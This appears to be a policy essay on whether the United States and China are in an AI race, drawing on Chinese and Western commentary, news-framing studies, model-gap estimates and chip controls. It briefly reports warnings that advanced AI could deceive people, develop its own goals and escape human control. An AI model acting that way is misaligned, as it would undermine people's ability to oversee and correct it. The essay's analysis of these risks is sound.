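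Chinese military planners now expect war to become "intelligentised", with AI central to it, just as data and networks earlier made it "informatised". Xi did not mention this transition in Shanghai, but the new Five-Year Plan makes it a priority for the armed forces, according to Janes, a defence publisher.

### The Chinese case against the race frame

Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has made one of the fullest Chinese arguments against calling AI a race. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that the description is misleading because even the most advanced systems depend on supply chains, researchers and open-source software from many countries. Like Western critics, Xiao thinks that talk of a race rewards speed and contributes to a security dilemma, and that it makes sharing information about dangers politically awkward.

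Xiao's most distinctive point is that when an AI system fails, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the failure was an accident or deliberate. If a faulty Chinese system disrupted an American network, Washington might take it for an attack, and because AI works so fast, officials would have little time to find out. Xiao does not expect a grand bargain and proposes small steps, such as comparing safety tests, rehearsing responses to accidents together and agreeing on what technical terms mean.

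Xiao accepts that the two countries will go on competing. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published in March, traces the trouble to American policy, which first treated AI as a general technology and later as a matter of national security. That account leaves out much of China's own role. The State Council included defence in its 2017 plan, and the military authors in Zeng's sample, though reacting to the United States, already believed in a race and were calling for China to catch up years before the chip controls of 2022.

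State media make a simpler version of the argument. In September, Chen (2026) argued in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the party tabloid Global Times, that crowning a winner would clearly not make shared risks disappear. China Daily, an official English-language newspaper, used almost exactly the shared-risk frame when it wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

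### Beijing rejects a slowdown

Both newspapers were responding to an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 12 September 2026. Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and said a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also called for tighter limits on China's access to chips and American models, which he expected to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

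Two days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry, responding to a separate American accusation of distillation by Chinese firms, said that Washington wanted a monopoly. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao said that Amodei was protecting his company from cheaper Chinese models.

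None of them denied that AI was dangerous. On the day of Guo's first reply, Chinese regulators released a new version of their AI safety framework, in which they warned that AI might develop beyond human control. The next day Guo called for stronger safeguards to prevent this, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). President Trump also rejected a slowdown that week, but he called the danger a "hoax", as Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported.

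Beijing's reply is weak evidence of whether it would accept a slowdown that applied equally to both countries, because Amodei had not offered one. No government is likely to welcome a safety plan meant to leave it further behind. Still, Chinese AI executives have generally not asked for a slowdown, and officials count on AI for economic growth, so Beijing might have rejected even a fairer offer.

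### Concern about risk, or a bid for influence?

Some observers believe that Chinese leaders are genuinely worried about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, collected the leaders' statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos of "reckless competition among countries". Chinese scientists have gone further, with Andrew Yao, a leader of the China AI Safety and Development Association, warning that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

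The association launched in February 2025 with government support and is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called its creation a pivotal moment but expected it to face substantial challenges at home.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, however, told DigiChina that WAICO is a way to compete with the United States over global rules and to push developing countries towards Chinese AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Chinese leaders gave safety little attention when their models lagged, and became more interested in it as those models approached the frontier. Lu left open whether this was because the danger now seems closer or because a country hoping to lead has to sound responsible.

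Another possible motive is relief from chip controls. In Shanghai, Xi called for keeping AI under human control. In the same part of the speech, he called for opposing the "overstretching" of national security, a standard Chinese complaint about American restrictions. MIRI's quotations all come from after the 2022 controls, so their dates can't show whether this was a motive.

In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, Yale researcher Emmie Hine describes China's cooperative language as a blend of real belief and diplomatic strategy. Since the two can coexist, it is more useful to ask how much Beijing would give up for safety when safety conflicts with its other aims.

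Speeches are easy to make, so the best evidence would be actions that a government would be unwilling to take if it only wanted influence or chips. For example, Beijing could require Chinese developers to pass demanding safety tests, even if that delayed their best models. Lu says the current requirements for such models are modest. Arcesati would watch whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or just to tighter control of the industry.

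Open-source AI is a better test of whether officials will give up influence for safety, because publishing a model wins China users abroad but also makes the model available to criminals. Blocking the release of a popular model because it failed a safety test would show that they will. A general limit on exports would be weaker evidence, because officials could have other reasons for it. When reports of possible limits appeared in the summer, Arcesati could not tell whether officials feared dangerous AI or the loss of Chinese know-how.

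Leaders' remarks to each other are also better evidence of their views than their remarks to foreigners. Xi raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, six months before the Shanghai speech, though he was speaking about future technologies in general. Chen Yixin's worry about the regime is probably sincere too, but it gives him a reason to control AI inside China and no obvious reason to cooperate with Washington.

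If Beijing joined safety work without any relief from chip controls, that would be good evidence that it is concerned about AI risk, but insisting on relief first would not prove that it is unconcerned. Xiao wrote in March that Western governments expect to build trust through rules and openness, while Chinese diplomats tend to see trust as a precondition for cooperation. A Chinese official who feared an AI accident might therefore still want Washington to ease the controls first.

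## How common is the race frame in news coverage?

Most news articles about AI do not describe it as a race. In a large study of American coverage from 2012 to 2020, about 1.4 per cent of the articles that mentioned AI presented it as a competition. This was still the most common of the four frames in the study. More recent research has mainly measured the tone of coverage and the risks it mentions. All these results depend on how researchers decide whether an article contains a frame.

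### How researchers detect a frame

To count a frame, such as AI being a race, researchers have to define it so that different people or programs will find it in the same articles. The easiest way is to search for words. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) counted an article if it mentioned AI within 20 characters (about three or four words) of a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik". A computer can apply this rule to millions of articles and get the same result every time. But it would count a report on a school's AI competition and miss an article about Washington's fear that Beijing will get there first.

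A word search also can't show whether a writer accepts the frame. The quotation marks in DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) suggest some doubt about the word "race", but a search would count it like any other use. The results also depend on the search terms. Heeks and He (2024), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, point out that "arms race" and "cold war" present the other country as a threat to national security, which "race" and "competition" need not do. A search that combines all four terms finds more articles but doesn't capture this difference.

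Human readers can pick up irony and implied meaning, but they disagree with each other. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) had two trained coders look for seven frames in 100 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. They measured the coders' agreement using kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The coders scored 0.57 on their first attempt and 0.84 on their second, after discussing their differences. The international relations frame was the hardest, with a first score of 0.39. Coders may have similar trouble with articles about the United States and China.

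Language models are the newest method. In the same test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.63 against one human coder's labels, while a simple program that learned from word counts scored 0.28. On the international relations frame, the model scored 0.51 and the word-count program did no better than chance. Much stronger models released since then may do better. But a model can only be as accurate as the human labels it has to match, and small changes in its instructions can change its answers.

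Rare frames are also hard to measure, because a program can be right about most articles and still miscount them. The word-count program agreed with the human coder on 83 per cent of its decisions despite its poor kappa, because most articles lack any given frame and "no" is usually the right answer. Suppose one article in 100 contains the race frame. A program that marks every article "no" will be 99 per cent accurate but find none of the race articles. A program that finds them all but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other articles will report about twice as many race articles as there are.

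### CSET's two counts

CSET began with a small study, *Mainframes*, of more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles that described AI as a competition grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. The peak came two years before China published its AI plan, so it was probably not a reaction to the plan.

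The researchers also sorted the uses of the frame by purpose. Most writers used it to explain the state of the world. A smaller but growing share used it to argue for a change, or criticised the frame. Both of these uses were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion pieces, than in Reuters, a news agency. Articles that criticised the frame still counted as uses of it, so an essay denying that there was an AI arms race would have raised the total.

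For the second study, Imbrie and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and 3,207 of these used at least one of four frames: competition, "killer robots" (weapons that choose their own targets), "world without work" (AI replacing workers), and "economic gold rush" (the wealth AI might create).

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
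|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The competition frame was the most common of the four, appearing in 53 per cent of the articles that used any of them, but it appeared in only 1.4 per cent of all articles that mentioned AI. Most of the other articles had no clear frame. Many were financial reports or product announcements, or mentioned AI only in passing.

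In this study too, the frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled off. But total AI coverage grew so fast that 43 per cent of the frame's uses over the nine years came in 2020 alone. Someone who noticed only the race stories would have seen more of them every year, and could have thought the frame's share was growing.

### How far to trust the 1.3 per cent

The true figure could be higher. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles in which their search had found no frame, and six contained one. If that sample was typical, the search missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as it found. Six is too few for a precise estimate, and the missed articles could have used any of the four frames. But even if twice as many articles used a frame as the search found, about 95 per cent of AI articles used none.

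The frame's share also depends on which sources are counted. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, supplied about 43 per cent of the AI articles and 30 per cent of the uses of the competition frame. Leaving them out would raise the frame's share over the whole period to about 1.7 per cent. The share was roughly 3 per cent in The New York Times, which used the killer robots frame slightly more often. The database did not include The Washington Post or The Wall Street Journal, and Imbrie and colleagues advised caution because adding sources would change the results.

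As a measure of US–China competition, however, the figure is too high in one respect, because it includes competition between companies. Articles with the competition frame mentioned Google more than any other organisation. AI companies made up 36 per cent of the organisations in these articles, and foreign governments about 1 per cent. A story about Google and Amazon competing for customers counted the same as one about the United States and China. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that later studies separate the two kinds of competition but did not do so themselves, so their study gives no figure for how often articles described a race between the two countries.

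They did not count the shared-risk frame either. The closest frame they counted was killer robots, whose search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". It was nearly as common as competition in 2015, when campaigners against autonomous weapons were especially active, but by 2020 it was the rarest of the four. ChatGPT appeared two years later and brought much more public discussion of AI's dangers, so the 2020 figure is weak evidence of how common the frame is now.

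### Comparing newspapers in different countries

In *A 'New Arms Race'?*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) studied how newspapers portray the competition between the two countries. They analysed 3,055 articles from The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, by combining human reading with lists of words that indicated each frame and software that recognises the names of people, places and organisations. Both newspapers described AI as powerful and versatile, but they portrayed risks and conflicts differently. The Washington Post was more critical of AI, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence.

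The South China Morning Post is a poor guide to the mainland press. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a 2024 study of Chinese state-aligned media that found a steady emphasis on national pride and optimism and almost no mention of risk. Chinese officials were already warning foreign audiences about AI's dangers by then. Zhang Jun, for example, spoke of a stop button at the United Nations in 2023. The contrast is consistent with the view that such warnings are partly diplomacy, though the study examined media coverage, not officials' beliefs.

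*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using 8,924 English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to give the moral of each story in a sentence and a few keywords.

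North American stories were more likely than the others to have morals about scepticism, risk, greed or bias. They were less likely to have morals about competitiveness, which we might expect to be common if American newspapers were preoccupied with a race. But they were also less likely to have morals about cooperation, which is the remedy in the shared-risk frame.

Much of this caution was not specific to AI. Piper and Pearman also studied 4,000 articles on other subjects from the same outlets and found that North American news was more negative in general. A North American AI story had about a 33 per cent chance of being negative, compared with 41 per cent for a North American story on another subject and 13 to 15 per cent for an AI story from the other regions. North American AI stories were 15 percentage points more likely to contain a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points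 once the researchers allowed for the difference in tone.

An article can be cautionary without expressing a belief in shared risk. Piper and Pearman counted "security" as a cautionary keyword, so an article warning that China's AI threatened American security could count as cautionary while using the race frame. The two models also often chose different keywords, although human readers judged most of them at least moderately relevant.

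*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted the risks covered in 12,385 articles from six countries that reported some harm from AI between 2022 and 2024. Of the American articles, 37 per cent covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31 per cent covered malicious use and 20 per cent covered unsafe or unreliable AI systems. In articles about unsafe or unreliable systems, left-wing outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak safeguards, and right-wing outlets about human extinction or loss of control. The American right-wing press was therefore covering the gravest shared risks while many Republican politicians argued for developing AI quickly. However, the seven risk categories did not include rivalry between countries, and an article can describe a danger without suggesting that the United States and China should tackle it together.

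China is more prominent in studies that sample articles about China. *Digital technology races between China and the US* (Xie and Jiang, 2025) examined 2,106 reports on Chinese digital technology in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal from 2016 to 2023 and found growing "techno-nationalism", which treats technology as a matter of national power and security. The sample also covered subjects such as 5G networks and online shopping, and it left out the many AI articles that never mention China. The study is therefore better evidence of how these newspapers cover Chinese technology than of how often they call AI a race.

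### Racial themes in arms-race language

A count also treats a dry reference to "AI rivalry" the same as an insult to Chinese people. McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril*, published in the journal Big Data & Society, examines that difference and argues that American talk of an AI arms race often draws on older racial ideas about China.

One framing presents the contest as a clash between Confucian and Judeo-Christian civilisations. In 2019, for example, the journalist Craig Smith traced China's advantage in AI partly to Confucius and wrote that Chinese citizens accept limits on their freedom with surprising "docility". This framing makes cooperation look hopeless because it treats the two countries as opposites by nature, whereas governments can negotiate a dispute over chips or military software.

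The second is to revive the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of invasion or domination by people from Asia. McInerney compares current coverage with American alarm about Japanese carmakers in the 1980s. In 1982 two car workers in Detroit beat to death Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman with no connection to Japan, and blamed him for the loss of American jobs. McInerney fears that the AI race will likewise lead Americans to treat Chinese people in the United States as agents of a foreign state. The main recent example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. According to an MIT Technology Review investigation, 88 per cent of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

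McInerney selected relevant articles from daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" in 2022 and 2023. This method can show that racial themes occur and how they work, but not how common they are. Several of the clearest examples also come from officials and commentators rather than reporters. The link to violence and prosecutions rests on historical comparison, since the Chin case came decades before the AI race and the China Initiative covered much more than AI. McInerney accepts that criticism of the Chinese government's repression is legitimate, but objects to language that treats the government's conduct as a trait of Chinese people.

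### Coverage since 2025

All these counts cover articles published before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they miss the coverage of Kimi K3 and of the two governments' agreement on an incident channel in 2026. Evidence since then is more impressionistic. Columbia Journalism Review observed in 2025 that much of the reporting on DeepSeek treated it as a geopolitical story, as the investor Marc Andreessen had when he called it "AI's Sputnik moment". In May 2026, Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* described China's growing role in American arguments about technology as an "all-purpose bogeyman" against slowing down.

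These accounts suggest that the race frame is more common now than in 2020, but they concern moments when one would most expect it. A Chinese company had just surprised the American industry in the first case, and lobbyists were campaigning for data centres in the second. Ordinary AI coverage may have changed much less. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American newspapers, found that they mostly wrote cautiously about everyday uses of AI, but were more positive when the only people discussing a product were its developers or sellers.

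Counts of news articles also leave out much of what people see. Alexandr Wang's call to win the "AI War" ran in The Washington Post as an advertisement, and the influencers whom Build American AI paid to warn about China posted their videos on social media. Counts also don't measure how many people read each article, so a front-page story counts the same as a press release that almost nobody opened.

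Imbrie and colleagues call frames a "barometer of public perceptions", but they measured only the articles, and readers may ignore or reject a frame. Politics can also influence the press, since reporters quote officials who talk about a race, and articles with the competition frame mentioned Donald Trump more than anyone else. Counting articles cannot show whether race stories influenced policy either. Years of race stories preceded the chip controls of 2022, but so did intelligence briefings, company lobbying and the NSCAI's report. To learn whether race stories change readers' minds, researchers have to show different stories to similar groups of people and compare their answers.

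## Are the United States and China in fact racing?

The United States and China compete in military and commercial AI, and each has changed its policies in response to the other. There is much less evidence that the two governments are racing to AGI. Several Chinese companies want to build it, and their best models are only months behind American ones, but the Chinese government has not organised the country's chips and money around that goal.

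### What counts as a race

Two countries are racing if both want to reach the same thing first, or at least not to fall behind, and each changes what it does because of the other. They can also develop the same technology quickly without racing, if each wants it for its own reasons and would move just as fast if the other did not exist. Evidence of a race therefore has to show a common aim and a response from both countries, not just one.

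A person can believe that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage without believing that China is racing to build AGI, or the reverse. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin considers the competition real but thinks Washington has misunderstood it.

### The "dangerous fiction" argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for global dominance largely a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces a passage in which he finds it plausible that AI could one day let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. But he rejects the claim that China is racing for that advantage. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

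*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, reports that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent. They see current methods as a promising step, but probably not enough to reach it. According to Transformer, China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gain more from such technologies by using them widely than by developing them first.

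Yi-Ling Lu notes in Transformer that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which she considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. Such a move would show more commitment than a written plan, because chips are scarce in China and the government would have to take them from companies that want them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the real race to AGI is between American companies, and one index of model intelligence is consistent with this. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between. Anthropic's closest rivals on that index were therefore American.

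Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions. They also see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

The argument that China is not racing has two weaknesses. Public evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, although one on the American scale would need data centres that are hard to hide. More seriously, China's restraint may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If that is the main reason, their aims could change once they have more chips, and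 supporters of export controls could argue that the controls have prevented a race. Graham Webster of Stanford gives a reason unrelated to chips. He rarely sees in Chinese discussion the American idea of AGI as a heroic achievement that begins a new era for humanity.

### Chinese interest in AGI

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) makes the fullest case that China is pursuing AGI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city published measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore new paths to AGI. Shanghai announced its own AGI programme in April 2025, the same month Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson argues that Beijing pursues frontier research and wide adoption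 together, so its push for adoption is not evidence that it is neglecting frontier research.

Johnson's evidence is good reason to think that Chinese officials are not indifferent to AGI, but it is weaker evidence of a race, partly because the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. One of Johnson's examples is a "general artificial intelligence" competition in Inner Mongolia, which drew more than 120 businesses and sounds more like industrial promotion than a bid for superintelligence. Zhu Songchun, the director of the Beijing institute, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI will have to interact with the physical world. Johnson also says that the AI+ plan of August 2025 "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark, but Lu points out that the plan never mentions AGI.

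Chinese companies have been more explicit. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* describes some Chinese entrepreneurs, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, as believers in the arms race. But in June 2026 Kyle Chan said on the Brookings podcast that people in China were mostly "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they took AI very seriously without making AGI their main goal.

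By November that description needed updating. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) thought that Chinese AI companies now believed in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, "a very plain idea". A company might pursue self-improvement just to cut research costs, but it would still be working on the technology that Americans who believe in a race to AGI fear most.

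Official interest has grown too, though mostly in the dangers. In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for a slowdown. A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously might build safeguards or start a crash programme to reach it first, and the article is compatible with either.

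### How far behind are Chinese models?

People often cite the small gap between American and Chinese models as proof of a race. Several organisations have estimated this gap in months, based on the age of the American models that Chinese models now match. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and found that every leading model since 2023 has been American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, as reported in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Britain's AI Security Institute compared models with published weights to closed ones, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

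| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and leading closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models and the Western frontier | Up to 9 months |

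Evaluators disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is widening. In May CAISI thought it was, while the independent company Artificial Analysis found it roughly steady. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the autumn, which put Chinese models slightly further behind. In April Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the two countries' best models were 2.7 per cent apart. But a few points on a test can represent months of work, so "near parity" and "eight months behind" may describe much the same situation.

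We would expect a small gap between the leader and a capable follower, whether or not the follower is trying to overtake. Following takes fewer resources than leading because the leader's discoveries get published, copied and reverse-engineered. Lawfare argues that racing ahead therefore often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" campaigns, according to The Korea Times. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. If the accusation is right, these companies badly want to keep up, which is some evidence of racing. But a company that learns mainly from a rival's models will find it hard to pass that rival, and will slow down if the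 rival does.

China also does not have to race to reach AGI. If the usual lag held, a Chinese company would build it about seven months after the first American company did, even if Beijing had never made it a goal. The lag might not hold if the first AGI greatly accelerated its owner's research.

### Money and chips

The United States spends far more on AI than China does, and most of the money is private. Private investors put about $286 billion into American AI in 2025, and Chan said last June that estimates for spending on American data centres and computing in 2027 had reached a trillion dollars or more. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

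Private investment figures leave out much of China's AI effort. A New York Times report, summarised in enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, cites an estimate that state-guided funds invested more than $184 billion in Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025. Much of this is for practical uses, such as robots to replace workers as the population ages. In January 2026 Xi called for a "whole-of-nation" approach but warned provinces against reckless spending, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. National data centres had so much idle computing power that the authorities had begun selling it. If the government were set on training the world's largest model, it would probably have used some of that power itself.

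The two countries respond to each other most clearly over chips. Washington restricts them to slow China down, and Chinese companies look for substitutes or ways around the restrictions. An opinion article, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at $10 billion. After Washington tightened the rules in November on renting chips in other countries, Zhipu reportedly delayed new models. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Chan thinks the controls are slowing Chinese laboratories now but giving Beijing a strong reason to build a supply chain that Washington cannot cut off.

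### Military and commercial competition

The evidence of a race is stronger for military AI than for AGI. Chinese officers cited the Pentagon's 2014 strategy as a reason for urgency. American commissioners then cited China's 2017 plan when they asked for much higher Pentagon spending on AI. Each side gave the other's programmes as a reason for its own, as happens in a security dilemma.

The United States and China would develop some military AI even without their rivalry, because armed forces want it for many purposes. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, cites foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran, a use with no obvious connection to a race with China. Much military AI is secret, so outsiders know more about what each side says it wants than about what its systems can do.

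Commercial competition is easier to see. Chinese developers are racing, but often over cost and adoption rather than capability, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. American companies have privately told R. David Edelman that they are uncomfortable using Chinese models but do so because the models cost about 5 per cent as much as American ones. The coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one.

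American companies have responded. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that strong Chinese open models had already changed OpenAI's decisions about open-source releases by 2025. In August 2026, a month after Kimi K3, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, though the timing alone does not prove that Kimi was the reason. These companies plainly compete across the border, but they compete for customers, and several of them can gain customers at once.

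### Testing the case for the race frame

Evidence that China is not yet racing does not refute the best-known defence of the AGI version, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, because he wrote about what might happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes". He mainly argues that once AI can rapidly improve itself, a lead of a few months could decide who dominates militarily. In his view, a "healthy lead" would also let the United States slow down at the critical moment to make its systems safe, and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. In an essay the same year, Dario Amodei similarly hoped that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

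Rendall and colleagues see several problems with this plan. China might attack before the United States achieved superintelligence, and even afterwards Washington would have to intimidate or overthrow a nuclear-armed government without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. And the plan works only if American leaders want to use their lead for safety, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in that.

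They may also never think the lead is large enough. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States must be before it can afford to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, she writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. People who concede that Chinese models are behind often say that China has some other advantage that will soon let it catch up. Qian checked several of these claims:

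- **Talent.** Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace missing chips.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

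Amodei's worry about slowing down is still reasonable. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that Chinese engineers said they were months or more behind and that an existential threat seemed distant. It concludes that Chinese developers would not slow down while American ones refined their models. If so, a long American pause could let them overtake American developers, even though Beijing is not racing to AGI. How soon that would happen depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American discoveries, which nobody has measured well.

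David Sacks makes a different case, since his version of winning does not require AGI. The success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3 supports his view of the AI market, but it does not show that the United States would lose that market, let alone its security, because of a safety test lasting a few weeks.

### How a false claim can become true

Suppose an American official says that China is racing to build AGI when it is not. The US government believes the official, further restricts chip exports to China and funds a crash programme to build AGI. Chinese leaders had thought of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, but they now conclude that the Americans expect AGI to decide who rules the world, and they start a crash programme of their own. The official's claim is now true, and the official can cite the Chinese programme as proof of having been right from the start, although China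 began it in response to the American one.

Lu warns that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling, and Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. To conclude that this has happened, we would first need to see Chinese behaviour change. For example, Beijing might gather scarce chips into one or two projects, stop companies from publishing their best models, or waive safety rules to save time. The change would have to come after American actions, and Chinese officials would have to cite those actions as a reason, preferably in documents not meant for foreigners.

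Timing alone can mislead, because leaders also change their minds in response to the technology. Johnson thinks Chinese leaders came to see AGI as attainable after DeepSeek's R1, which was a Chinese success. Other trends began before the current rivalry. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied almost two million AI papers and compared how often countries collaborated and cited each other with what their output would predict. American and Chinese researchers did both less than expected, and the shortfall had been growing since the 2000s, so talk of an AI race after 2017 cannot have started it.

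By this standard, the prophecy has largely come true for chips, since Chinese companies have changed their hardware because of the American controls. It has not clearly come true for AGI. Beijing's institute dates from 2020, two years before the main chip controls, and in the summer of 2026 the leading Chinese companies were still publishing the weights of their best models, which American rivals could study.

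## How could a change of frame change what governments do?

A new description of AI competition could change policy by altering what leaders believe, which policies they can defend at home, or how the rival government interprets their intentions. The new policy would not necessarily be more cautious. A warning that AI is dangerous can persuade a government to hold back, but if the warning also makes AI sound powerful enough to decide who rules the world, it gives that government another reason to race.

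### What leaders believe

Leaders act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the actual danger. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) separated two parts of this perception: how much a government will sacrifice for extra security, and how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. A frame can shift both. An American president who expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all the others will accept serious risks to avoid coming second. A president who thinks the two countries are competing for customers will accept much less risk.

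A frame can also keep people from seeing an option. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer compared what would happen if Britain built a railway alone, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. The memo never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Someone who only asks whether America or China is ahead in AI may forget that both could go more slowly.

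The American argument over the hydrogen bomb shows how much can depend on what people imagine would happen if they lost. Both sides were considering the same weapon and the same rival, but opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Russians got the bomb first.

Beliefs may matter even more with AGI because nobody has seen it. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability will depend on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are true. But a new frame is unlikely to change what officials think about things they can count, such as chip exports.

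### What leaders can defend at home

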